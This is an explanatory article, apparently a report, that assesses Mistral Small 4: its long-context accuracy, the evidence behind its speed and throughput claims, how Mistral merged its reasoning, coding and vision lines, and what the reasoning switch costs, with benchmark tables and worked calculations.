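A model may overlook or misread information even when it is well within its context window. Mistral AI has not published Small 4's accuracy on the same task at different text lengths, which would be the best evidence of how well it handles long texts. Its launch post gives a single score for long documents, 0.72 on the AA-LCR benchmark, and it warns in its Hugging Face collection that the compressed NVFP4 version does worse on long texts.

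Results for other models show how much depends on the task. The easiest kind of test hides a "needle", such as a specific number, in a long text and asks the model to find it. DeepSeek-V3 did well on this at every length up to 128,000 tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares three tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model than Small 4:

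| Task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find several planted values | 85.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Answer questions from documents | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| Find a fact worded differently from the question (NoLiMa) | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | not tested |

Finding planted values barely got harder as length increased, while accuracy on NoLiMa fell by more than half. A good needle score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do harder work with long documents.

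Language models also often make better use of the beginning and end of a text than of the middle. When researchers reordered the text in the NoLiMa test, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 39.9%.

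## Is it really 40% faster, with three times the throughput?

Both figures are plausible for some set-ups, but Mistral has not published enough detail for anyone to repeat its tests. No independent test seems to have compared Small 4 with Small 3 on identical hardware. In April 2026, Small 4 generated text about a fifth more slowly than Small 3.2 on Mistral's own service, but this is weak evidence about either claim.

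### What Mistral claimed and what it left out

Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle*, the card for a companion model, claims that Small 4 takes 40% less time per request than Small 3 in a latency-optimised set-up and handles three times as many requests per second in a throughput-optimised one. Taking 40% less time means being 67% faster, since a request that took Small 3 ten seconds would take Small 4 six.

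Users shouldn't expect both gains at once. Servers raise throughput by working on many requests together, and this makes each one slower.

Neither the launch post nor the model cards give:

- the type and number of processors
- how many requests the server handled at once
- the lengths of the prompts and answers
- which version of Small 3 Mistral used, and with how many bits per parameter
- whether Small 4's reasoning was on

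The guide for SGLang, a program for serving models, repeats both claims, but SGLang has only "TODO" where its own speed results should be.

Any of these details could change the result. Completion time depends heavily on answer length, so a model that writes less finishes sooner even if it is no faster per token. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, therefore recommends that testers control for length or report the time per token. The number of processors matters too, because a server with several can run several independent copies of Small 3. A fair test would count the total requests completed across all the copies.

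### Calculating and fetching

To write a token, a processor fetches parameters from memory and calculates with them. The slower of the two largely determines the speed.

Small 4 has about 6.6 billion active parameters against Small 3's 24 billion, so it needs 3.6 times less calculation per token. For a single request at one byte per parameter, it also reads only about 6 GB for each new token, against 24 GB for Small 3.

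If fetching were all that mattered, Small 4 would need only a quarter of the time Small 3 does. Mistral claims a saving of 40%, which is well within what the design allows. In practice, processors rarely fetch at full speed. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru et al., 2026) measured this for Qwen3-30B, Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model, on an NVIDIA H100. The expert layers used 45–49% of the available memory bandwidth, and the attention layers only 22–25%. Small 4 also has almost as many layers as Small 3 (36 against 40), and each layer adds some delay regardless of its size.

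### Why the number of requests matters

Servers usually batch many requests together, generating one token for each in a single pass. In a dense model, the server reads the parameters once for the whole batch. In a mixture of experts, different tokens use different experts, so the server reads more of the model as the batch grows.

If the router spreads tokens evenly, the expected number of experts in use in each layer is

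N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ)

where N is the number of experts, k the number each token uses and B the number of tokens in the batch. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give this formula. The table applies it to Small 4, with N = 128 and k = 4, and assumes one byte per parameter.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Small 4 reads | A dense 24-billion model reads |
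|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 GB | 24 GB |
| 8 | about 29 | 28 GB | 24 GB |
| 32 | about 82 | 76 GB | 24 GB |
| 128 | about 126 | 116 GB | 24 GB |

Small 4 reads more than the dense model once there are about seven requests. Real routers spread tokens less evenly across experts than the formula assumes, but *XShare* (2026) reports a similar rise, to 62% of all experts at 32 tokens and 95% at 64.

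The latency claim fits the top rows of the table, where a server handles one or a few requests at a time. The throughput claim is harder to explain, because with 32 or 128 short requests, the server has to read several times as much data for Small 4 as for Small 3 to generate the same number of tokens.

Small 4 could still come out ahead in two ways. One is by processing many tokens at once. Once a batch is large enough, calculation takes longer than fetching, and Small 4's 3.6-fold advantage in calculation starts to matter. A dense model reaches that point at roughly 100 to 200 tokens. Oncescu and colleagues put it at about 1,600 for Qwen3, which uses 1/16 of its experts for each token, and the same reasoning gives at least 3,200 for Small 4, which uses 1/32. Few servers generate answers to that many requests at once, but prompt tokens also count towards the batch, because the model processes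 a whole prompt together. The settings in vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* allow at most 128 requests at a time but up to 16,384 tokens per pass. Long prompts with short answers would therefore suit Small 4 best.

The other way is through its small KV cache. Suppose 128 requests each have 10,000 tokens of context. For every new token, a server running Small 3.1 would read about 210 GB of cache and 24 GB of parameters. With Small 4, it would read about 29 GB of cache and 116 GB of parameters, roughly 40% less in total. The smaller cache also lets more long requests fit in memory.

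So a threefold gain is possible with long prompts or very large batches, but unlikely with a few dozen short chats. "Three times" is a believable best case, because the gain in calculation is at most about 3.6 times.

Software can reduce the time spent loading experts. Oncescu and colleagues kept each token's top few experts and picked the others from those already loaded for other tokens in the batch. With 16 requests, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on the larger Qwen3-235B, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

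### Tests on known hardware

The missing detail about Small 3 could matter as much as the difference between the models. Fsas Technologies' *LLM Inference Performance Benchmark* (2026) tested two versions of Small 3 on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, with prompts and answers of 256 tokens each.

| | Small 3.1, 8 bits per parameter | Small 3.2, 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one user | 56.0 | 31.4 |
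| Peak tokens per second, many users | 6,503 | 2,873 |

The 8-bit version took 44% less time per token and had 2.3 times the peak throughput. The two versions have the same size and design, so nearly all of the difference probably comes from the number of bits. Mistral released Small 4 in an 8-bit format. If it compared that model with a 16-bit Small 3, the format alone could account for the whole latency gain and much of the throughput gain.

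The workload had an equally large effect. Small 3.1's peak fell from 6,503 to 2,394 tokens per second with prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 1,024.

Most published measurements of Small 4 come from hobbyists. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, users report speeds for the compressed NVFP4 version on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. One user, running vLLM, got 29 tokens per second for a single request and 74 in total for four. The time per token rose from 34 to 52 milliseconds. In a dense model it would have stayed nearly the same, so the delay from loading more experts is visible even with four requests. The delay is smaller than the formula suggests, though, since by that formula four tokens should need about 2.7 times as many parameters as one.

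The same user measured 20 tokens per second for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and 27 for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, two models of about the same size.

Small 4 can be roughly compared with Small 3 for a single user. *AMD Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) GPU LLM Performance Tests* reports 13.6 tokens per second for Small 3.1, compressed to about 4 bits, on a machine with a theoretical memory bandwidth of 256 GB per second. The Spark's chip has 273 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware. After adjusting for bandwidth, Small 4 took about half as long per token, a larger reduction than the 40% Mistral claims. But the two tests used different chips, programs and compression formats, so they are better evidence that Small 4 is faster than of how much faster it is.

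Data-centre figures are scarcer. The cloud company Vultr measured Small 4 on NVIDIA B200 processors with 1 to 512 simultaneous requests. Vultr's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* charts the results on a scale that runs to 57,000 tokens per second, but there is no matching chart for Small 3. A better check would be to run both models through a test like Artificial Analysis's, which uses fixed hardware and increases the number of simultaneous queries, each with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. That would show whether the threefold gain holds for that workload.

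### Guessing several tokens ahead

Mistral also offers a small add-on for **speculative decoding**, a way to write several tokens per pass. It uses a method called EAGLE and takes up only 390 megabytes. With Mistral's recommended settings, it works as follows:

1. The add-on, called the draft model, guesses the next three tokens.
2. Small 4 processes these guesses in a single pass, together with the last token it had settled on.
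3. It accepts the guesses in order until it reaches one it rejects, and puts its own token there. If it accepts all three, it adds a fourth.
4. The draft model continues from the new end of the text.

Each pass therefore produces between one and four tokens. The method doesn't reduce the quality of the text, because Small 4 checks every guess.

In a dense model, checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one, since the processor reads the same parameters either way. In Small 4, four tokens would use about 15 experts per layer, compared with 4 for a single token, if the router chose evenly. The processor would then read 2.7 times as much, so the draft model would have to yield about 2.7 tokens per pass to break even.

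Ranjan and colleagues tested ten mixture-of-experts models with three guesses per pass and found that checking the guesses adds less time in practice. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, so four tokens in Qwen3-30B used 19.5 experts per layer instead of the 29.1 expected by chance. The expert layers also ran more efficiently than the attention layers, taking 33% of the time despite holding 67% of that model's parameters. As a result, a checking pass took only about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary one, instead of almost twice as long, as predicted from the amount of data.

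Other tests came out worse. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that three guesses per pass made Mixtral 39% faster on code but 54% slower on mathematics. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that ordinary decoding was fastest on 33 of 37 prompts with the program llama.cpp on Apple hardware, where each extra guess added a full token's worth of expert data.

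The size of the experts may explain part of the disagreement. Ranjan and colleagues saw the best results for single requests in models with small experts, such as Qwen3-30B, whose experts are 4.5 megabytes each, compared with 168 megabytes for Mixtral's. Small 4's are about 25 megabytes each at 8 bits, so its gain could fall between those of the two models.

Mistral says the add-on increases throughput but gives no figure, and the DGX Spark results show no clear gain. A user named William ran Small 4 with EAGLE in SGLang and got about two tokens per pass. In two tests with a single request, each token after the first took an average of 30 and 37 milliseconds, against 34 in vLLM without EAGLE. With four requests, the EAGLE set-up was clearly slower, at 86 milliseconds against 52. Each pass took so much longer that producing two tokens at a time helped little or not at all.

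This comparison doesn't isolate EAGLE's effect, because the programs differ and William used random text, which is probably harder to predict than ordinary prose. Software settings alone had a large effect. When William turned on a newer scheduling option in SGLang, the total speed for eight requests with very short answers rose from 31 to 59 tokens per second.

Mistral's headline figures probably don't depend on the EAGLE add-on. NVIDIA's copy of the model card gives both figures first, then lists EAGLE among the ways "to further improve efficiency".

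### Speed on Mistral's own service

Artificial Analysis regularly measures how fast models answer through their developers' APIs. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) reproduces its April figures, as do two sister pages, but gives two speeds for some models, one at the top of the page and one in the text. The top figures are 157 tokens per second for Small 4 without reasoning and 197 for Small 3.2, and the text figures are 120 and 155. Small 4 was about a fifth slower in both sets, but mixing them, by comparing its 157 with Small 3.2's 155, would wrongly suggest that the models were equally fast.

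Small 4 also took longer to start, at 1.34 seconds against 0.57 for Small 3.2. Including that delay, a 500-token answer at the lower speeds in the text would have taken about 5.5 seconds from Small 4 and 3.8 from Small 3.2.

Mistral's latency claim would lead users to expect the opposite of these numbers, but they don't refute it. Mistral decides which processors each model runs on and how many requests share them. Bigger batches can make a model cheaper to run but slower for each user. Small 3.2 may have had better hardware or fewer users in April. The figures also can't test the throughput claim, because outsiders can see how fast their own requests are but not how many others the server is handling. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* states that its results are not meant to show the maximum performance of any hardware.

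Small 4's speed on the service later rose considerably, although its name and version stayed the same.

| Artificial Analysis measurement | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (text figures) | 142 | 120 |
| *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, undated | 165 | 142 |
| Overview of Mistral's models, undated | 186 | 164 |

All speeds are in tokens per second. The last row probably dates from autumn 2026, since the same page lists a preview of Mistral Large 4. Without reasoning, the speed had risen by more than a third since April. Changes to Mistral's servers or the load on them most likely caused the increase, so a single measurement is weak evidence about the model's design. Small 4 was still fast for its size. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* gives 179 tokens per second, against a median of 106 for open-weight models in its size class.

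Newer speeds aren't comparable with these because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, output speed has included the wait for the first token since 3 November 2026. No one can repeat the April comparison on the same service either, because Artificial Analysis now lists only one provider of Small 3.2, a different company called DeepInfra.

Artificial Analysis now emphasises the time a model needs per task in its Intelligence Index, a set of difficult tests. In November, it put this at 1.7 minutes for Small 4 with reasoning, against a median of 4.6 minutes for comparable models and 4.9 minutes for Mistral Medium 3.5. The firm calculates the time by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its output speed, rather than timing the tasks, so a model can do well by being fast or by being brief. Small 4's lead seems to come almost entirely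 from writing less. It wrote 23.9 million tokens in the tests, 37% of the median of 63.8 million, and its time per task was also 37% of the median.

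## How were reasoning, coding and vision combined in one model?

Mistral has not disclosed how it combined reasoning, coding and vision in Small 4. Its papers on earlier models explain how it trained each skill separately, and how Small 4 processes images is fairly well known. In Mistral's own tests, Small 4 matches or beats the company's specialised reasoning models. There seems to be no comparable result for coding agents, and Mistral now directs users of its last two coding-agent models to the larger Medium 3.5.

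### Magistral: rewards for correct answers

Mistral launched Magistral, its first line of reasoning models, in June 2025. The company's paper *Magistral* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000 after removing those whose answers were hard to check and those that were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. It added 35,000 programming problems with tests.

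The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them:

- An answer in the required format gets 0.1. Any other answer gets 0, and the program doesn't mark it further.
- A correct answer gets another 0.9. In mathematics, the program compares the final result with a reference. In programming, it runs the code on 20 tests, and the code must pass them all.
- An answer gets a bonus of 0.1 if the reasoning and the result are in the language of the question. It loses up to 0.1 if it comes close to the length limit or exceeds it.

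Training then compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. Suppose the model writes four answers in the right format and only one is correct. Without any adjustment for language or length, the answers score 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.325. The correct answer is 0.675 above the average, so training makes its tokens more likely, and it makes the tokens of the other three, each 0.225 below, less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, and Mistral drops the problem from that round.

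This method alone turned Mistral Medium 3 into Magistral Medium, raising its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, from 26.8% to 73.6%. To make the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, Mistral first trained Small 3 to imitate Magistral Medium's solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. Both steps together worked better than either alone on mathematics and code, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

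| Training of the 24-billion model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.4% | 52.2% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 46.4% | 68.8% |
| Both (Magistral Small) | 70.7% | 55.8% | 68.2% |

### Devstral: practice on real repositories

Devstral models act as coding agents. Instead of writing one piece of code in reply to a question, they explore a collection of files, run commands, edit the code and look at the results before deciding what to do next. Mistral developed the first one, released in May 2025, with All Hands AI, the company behind the agent software OpenHands. Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *Devstral*, describe how they turned Small 3 into such an agent:

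1. They ran an agent on programming tasks in SWE-Gym, a set of practice environments, and recorded everything it did.
2. They ran tests on the agent's final code to judge its quality.
3. They trained the model on a large set of recordings that passed a loose filter, then on a smaller set that passed the strictest one.
4. They had the newly trained model attempt more tasks and used the results for reinforcement learning.

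The usual test for such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in real software projects. Devstral Small solved 43.0% of them in one attempt and 46.8% with up to three attempts. With a limit of 30 steps per attempt, it solved only 36.8%, but raising the limit from 50 to 100 made no difference.

When run in the same agent software, Devstral Small beat Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, which are about 10 and 28 times its size. Rozière and colleagues took this as evidence for specialised models. They argued that software engineering is a different skill from competitive programming, on which developers had usually concentrated. Ten months later, Mistral presented Small 4 as removing the need for such specialised models.

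### Pixtral, and the path of an image

Pixtral 12B, released in September 2024, added image input to Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model. According to *Pixtral 12B* (2024), Mistral built a new 400-million-parameter image encoder and trained the model on many documents that mix pictures and text.

vLLM's guide describes Small 4's encoder as "Pixtral-style". The two are probably about the same size, because Hugging Face's parameter count for Small 4 is roughly 0.4 billion higher than the count for the text model alone. If the rest of the design carried over as well, an image takes this route:

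1. **Patches.** The software divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 1,540 by 1,540 pixels, the size in vLLM's guide, gives 110 rows of 110 patches, or 12,100 in total.
2. **Encoder.** The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in Pixtral 12B. It uses attention to relate the patches to one another, so the numbers for part of a letter can reflect the rest of the word.
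3. **Projector.** A small two-layer network converts each list to the length that the text model uses, which is 4,096 numbers in Small 4.
4. **Row markers.** A special token separates each row from the next, and another marks the end of the image. Without them, four rows of nine patches would be hard to tell from six rows of six.
5. **Text decoder.** The main model treats these image tokens exactly like text tokens.

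Pixtral's encoder represents position by rotation, as the text model does, but with separate rotations for rows and columns. This lets it handle images of different sizes and shapes. Earlier encoders typically expected a small square image, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so developers cut larger images into tiles and processed each tile separately.

Image tokens take up room in the context window and the KV cache. If every patch becomes one token, as in Pixtral 12B, a full-size image takes about 12,200 tokens, or almost 5% of Small 4's window, and about 270 MiB of cache. Some models merge neighbouring patches first, and merging each two-by-two square would cut both figures by about three quarters. Users can also save tokens by shrinking the image, but this loses detail.

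Small 4 added reasoning and agentic coding to a general model that could already read images. Mistral's Small 3.1 had accepted image input a year earlier, and the later specialist models Magistral Small 1.2 and Devstral Small 2 did too. This may explain why Mistral gives differing lists of the model lines that Small 4 unified. The top of the launch post names Magistral, Pixtral (the vision line) and Devstral. Further down, the post replaces Pixtral with the ordinary instruct models, which answer without reasoning first. The model card also lists Instruct, Reasoning (the new name for Magistral) and Devstral.

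### Three things "unify" could mean

Neither the launch post nor the model card describes Small 4's training data, the stages of its training or what part the older models played. There are three main ways to put several skills into one model:

- **Joint training.** The developer mixes chat, reasoning, coding and images in the same training, so the same parameters have to serve all of them.
- **Distillation.** The developer trains specialists first, collects their answers and trains a single model to imitate them. The specialists can have a completely different design. Mistral used this method when it trained Magistral Small on Magistral Medium's solutions.
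- **Merging weights.** The developer trains copies of one model on different skills and combines their parameters, for instance by averaging. A parameter that is 0.2 in the reasoning copy and 0.4 in the coding copy becomes 0.3.

Developers can also combine these methods. Mistral can't have made Small 4 by averaging the weights of Small 3, Magistral Small and Devstral Small, because those are dense models with a different layout. But it could have trained specialised copies of Small 4 and merged those. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes that later model as "merged", but explains only that one set of weights handles all the tasks, which would be true of any of the three methods.

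### Do the skills get in each other's way?

Training a model on one skill can make it worse at others. Mistral guarded against this even in its specialist models. It mixed ordinary language data into Devstral's training, and general instructions made up 10% of the examples that Magistral Small was trained to imitate.

Reasoning seems to combine well with the other skills. In an experiment reported in *Magistral*, Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, and its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 22.7% to 38.3%. Training on code alone raised the score on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, from 32.2% to 49.7%.

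Mistral used only text in Magistral's reinforcement learning, yet results on most image tests held steady or improved. The score rose by 5% to 70% on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions about pictures, and by 12% to 52.1% on a harder version. Magistral Medium also remained as good as Mistral Medium 3 at calling outside tools (87.4% against 87.2% on an internal test) and at following instructions (87.4% against 86.8%).

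These results make a combined model look feasible, but they leave out the hardest parts. Magistral was a reasoning model, so the tests don't show whether learning to reason at length makes a model's quick answers worse. They also don't cover training one model both to reason and to work as a coding agent.

### Does Small 4 replace the specialists?

The best evidence that it does is a chart from Mistral comparing Small 4, with reasoning on, with Magistral Small 1.2 and Magistral Medium 1.2. It covers four tests:

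- LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents
- AIME 2025, the following year's edition of the mathematics contest
- Collie, which asks for text that meets exact constraints, such as a given number of words
- LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems

The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* reports that Small 4's results were similar or better. That is a good reason to prefer Small 4 for reasoning, although Mistral ran the tests itself.

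The chart is weaker evidence that combining the skills doesn't reduce performance. Small 4 has about five times as many total parameters as Magistral Small and came out half a year after version 1.2, so it could have outperformed that model even if combining the skills had made it worse. Magistral Medium 1.2, from the next tier up, is a more demanding comparison. To measure the effect directly, Mistral would have to train a reasoning-only version of Small 4 and compare the two.

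There seems to be no like-for-like result for coding agents. The text of the launch post and the model card gives no SWE-bench score for Small 4, although Mistral reported one for both generations of Devstral and for Medium 3.5. LM Studio's *Devstral Small 2 2512* gives the score for the smaller of the two December 2025 models, and Willison's *Devstral 2* (2025) gives the larger model's.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | SWE-bench Verified |
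|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | May 2025 | 24 billion | 46.8% |
| Devstral Small 2 | December 2025 | 24 billion | 68.0% |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123 billion | 72.2% |
| **Mistral Small 4** | March 2026 | 119 billion | none found |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 77.6% |

The LiveCodeBench result doesn't show whether Small 4 is better or worse than Devstral Small 2 as a coding agent. The benchmark consists of self-contained competitive programming problems, which Rozière and colleagues distinguished from work on a real repository.

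Mistral has deprecated the specialist models below, and its documentation names a replacement for each, which offers a clue to how their abilities were combined. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays available until its announced retirement. The replacements are named in Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 2* (2025), *Magistral Small 1.2* (2025), *Magistral Medium 1.2* (2025) and *Devstral 2* (2025).

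| Specialist | Deprecated | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 27 February 2026 | Medium 3.5 |
| Magistral Small 1.2 | 30 April 2026 | **Small 4** |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 22 May 2026 | Medium 3.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 22 May 2026 | Medium 3.5 |

Small 4 succeeds Mistral's small reasoning model, but Medium 3.5 replaces the small coding agent, Devstral Small 2, even though Mistral lists coding agents among Small 4's intended uses. Medium 3.5 is a dense model, so it uses more than five times as many parameters per token as Devstral Small 2 and about 19 times as many as Small 4. The choice suggests that Mistral considers Medium 3.5 the better coding agent, though the company has not given its reasons.

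### One model or several?

The main argument for a single model is simplicity. An application with separate chat, reasoning and coding models has to send each request to the right one, and a wrong choice means a worse or slower answer. Tessl (2026), which makes AI coding tools, points to the extra work of running several systems that have to cooperate in one application. With Small 4, a company can deploy, test and update one model. It can also use the same servers for any mix of requests, rather than leave a coding model idle while a chat model is overloaded.

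Someone still has to decide whether to turn reasoning on for each request. Using one model instead of several also doesn't necessarily save memory. At one byte per parameter, Small 3.2, Magistral Small and Devstral Small 2 would together take up about 72 GB, compared with 119 GB for Small 4. The difference is larger for developers who only want a coding agent. Devstral Small 2 can run on a single RTX 4090 graphics card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory, and neither has nearly enough memory for Small 4.

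The other objection is that training the same parameters for both reasoning and ordinary chat may compromise quality, because reasoning calls for long, exploratory text and chat calls for a direct reply. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of April 2025 offered both modes in one model, but in July the Qwen team announced that it would train instruct and thinking models separately to get the best quality from each.

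Qwen later returned to the combined design. Its Qwen3.5 models, released from February 2026, reason by default, but users can turn the reasoning off. Qwen's 2025 decision to drop that design is therefore weak evidence against combined models in general, though it shows that an experienced team found at the time that the compromise had significant drawbacks.

Medium 3.5 is Mistral's best evidence that a combined model can match a specialist at agentic coding. It is almost the same size as Devstral 2 and scores 5.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral AI reports that Medium 3.5 beats the Devstral models on every benchmark. But it is almost five months newer than Devstral 2, so better data or training methods could account for the lead.

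### What Mistral did next

Mistral kept the combined design in Medium 3.5, which replaced Medium 3.1 and Magistral in its chat assistant, Le Chat, and Devstral 2 in its coding agent, Vibe. Like Small 4, Medium 3.5 reads images and lets users turn reasoning on or off for each request, but Mistral trained its image encoder from scratch.

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral first released as a preview on 6 October 2026, is also a general-purpose model. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* presents it as one model for coding, agentic work and images. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, the model's image encoder has 1.6 billion parameters. That is about four times as many as Small 4's encoder appears to have.

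The three specialist lines have ended, at least for now. Mistral AI's mid-2026 overview of its models listed every Magistral, Devstral and Pixtral model as deprecated or retired, although it still featured Devstral 2 at the top of the page.

Mistral still makes some specialised models. The same overview lists separate models for speech, reading scanned documents, moderation and code completion, which fills in code as a programmer types. According to Mistral AI's blog, the company has also added new ones since Small 4, including Robostral Navigate, which steers robots, and Shieldstral, which detects unsafe content. Some specialised models are now built on combined ones. The theorem-proving model Leanstral is based on Small 4, and Mistral plans to use Large 4 as the basis for "a new generation of specialized and optimized Mistral models".

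## What does the reasoning switch do, and what does it cost?

Setting reasoning_effort to "high" makes Small 4 write out its working before it answers. In tests from April 2026, this raised its score on difficult science questions from 57% to 77% and more than doubled its success rate as a customer-support agent. It also used about 13 times as many output tokens. In November, users waited about 13 seconds longer for an answer to begin.

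### One line in the prompt

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. Software puts the messages, instructions and settings into that form with a prompt template. A copy of Small 4's template, Hugging Face's *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*, puts them in this order:

1. the system prompt, which contains the developer's general instructions
2. descriptions of any tools the model can call
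3. a short settings line that gives reasoning_effort as "none" or "high"
4. the conversation

Switching modes changes only the settings line. Both modes use the same parameters and the same amount of computation per token. Small 4 responds differently to the two values because of its training, presumably on examples of both.

If a developer changes the reasoning setting partway through a conversation, the server has to process the whole conversation again. The line with the setting comes before the conversation, and stored keys and values depend on the text before them. The server can reuse only what it stored for the system prompt and the tools.

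With "high", the model writes its reasoning between two THINK markers and then gives the answer. *vllm_mlx.reasoning.mistral_parser*, part of the documentation for vllm-mlx, describes these markers in Mistral's earlier reasoning models as special tokens, with their own entries in the vocabulary. Software can therefore easily separate the reasoning from the answer. Mistral's API returns the reasoning and the answer as two chunks. With "none", it returns plain text, so an application written to expect plain text may fail when a developer turns reasoning on.

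Mistral AI's model card describes the "none" setting as "Do not use reasoning", while the company's documentation, *Reasoning*, says that the model "thinks minimally" and leaves the thinking out of the response. In either case, the model can still explain its steps in the answer.

### Two settings, with no "low"

Small 4 has only two reasoning settings, "none" and "high", according to Mistral's documentation and the guides for vLLM and SGLang. The template produces an error for anything else, including "low" and "medium".

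Developers may still see other values, because Mistral's API has one list of values for all its models. "Low" and "medium" work with Mistral Large 4, which always reasons and doesn't accept "none".

If a request doesn't specify a setting, Small 4's template uses "none". LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, uses "high" by default, so the same question can take much longer to answer there than in a program that keeps the template's default.

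On launch day, Willison tried the model through Mistral's API but couldn't find how to set the reasoning effort in the documentation. A week later, on 23 March, he added a link to new instructions. An early version of those instructions, Mistral AI's *Adjustable*, warned that Mistral's own programming library did not yet fully support the setting.

### Recommended temperatures

Mistral recommends a **temperature** of 0.7 with reasoning on and between 0 and 0.7 with it off, depending on the task. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities.

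Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.7, they are 81% and 19%, and at 0.1 the first token is almost certain. At 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

A low temperature suits tasks such as copying data from an invoice, where variety doesn't help. Mistral doesn't explain why it chose 0.7 for reasoning. One common reason to avoid very low values is that a model can get stuck repeating itself when it writes a long chain of steps.

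### Why writing steps can help

Mistral's documentation illustrates the setting with a puzzle. John is one of four children. The first sister is 4, and next year the second sister will be twice as old as the first. The third sister is two years older than the second and half the age of her older brother. How old is John?

The solution takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before:

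- Next year the first sister will be 5, so the second will be 10. She is 9 now.
- The third sister is 9 + 2 = 11.
- John is 2 × 11 = 22.

If the model answers at once, it has to work all this out in a single pass through its 36 layers, before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the steps, it makes a new pass for each token and can use attention to look back at the "9" and the "11" it has already written, much as a person uses scratch paper.

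Extra text helps only if the model has learned which steps are useful and when to check them, which was the purpose of the training behind Magistral. A mistake in the text can also cause more mistakes, because later steps build on it.

### What the scores show

Artificial Analysis tested Small 4 with and without reasoning in spring 2026. It has since replaced these tests in its index, and the figures below come from other sites' copies of its data. Dataconomy has both sets of scores but dropped some decimal points, and it lists one reasoning score as "769%". LLMBase's *Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* has the correct decimal points for the scores without reasoning, and Design for Online has them for the scores with reasoning.

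| Test | What it asks the model to do | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 57.1% | 76.9% | 19.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many academic fields | 3.7% | 9.5% | 5.8 |
| SciCode | Write Python code for laboratory research problems | 28.1% | 38.0% | 9.9 |
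| IFBench | Follow precise instructions about the form of an answer | 32.8% | 48.2% | 15.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete technical tasks by typing computer commands | 10.6% | 17.4% | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (Tau2) | Help a simulated customer fix a phone problem | 18.4% | 41.2% | 22.8 |

Reasoning raised the score on every test. Among these six, the gain in percentage points was largest on Tau2, and the gain on AA-LCR, a test on long documents, was about as large. The largest relative gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose to more than two and a half times what it was without reasoning, but the model still got nine out of ten questions wrong. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning almost halved the errors. It also took Small 4 past the 65% that experts with PhDs achieve, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

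The Tau2 gain may be so large partly because errors add up over a conversation. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes about 20% of ten-step tasks. At 92% per step, it completes 43%. But scores on Terminal-Bench Hard, which also takes many steps, improved much less, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The Terminal-Bench gain is also the least certain. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 44 tasks with three attempts at each, or 132 in total. The scores correspond to 14 successes without reasoning and 23 with it, a difference that could partly be luck. On Tau2, successes rose from 63 to 141 out of 342, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

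These scores measure what long, trained reasoning adds to an ordinary short explanation, because the model can write out steps in either mode. The GPQA prompt requires only that the last line contain the answer, so the model can explain itself first. The Humanity's Last Exam prompt requires an explanation.

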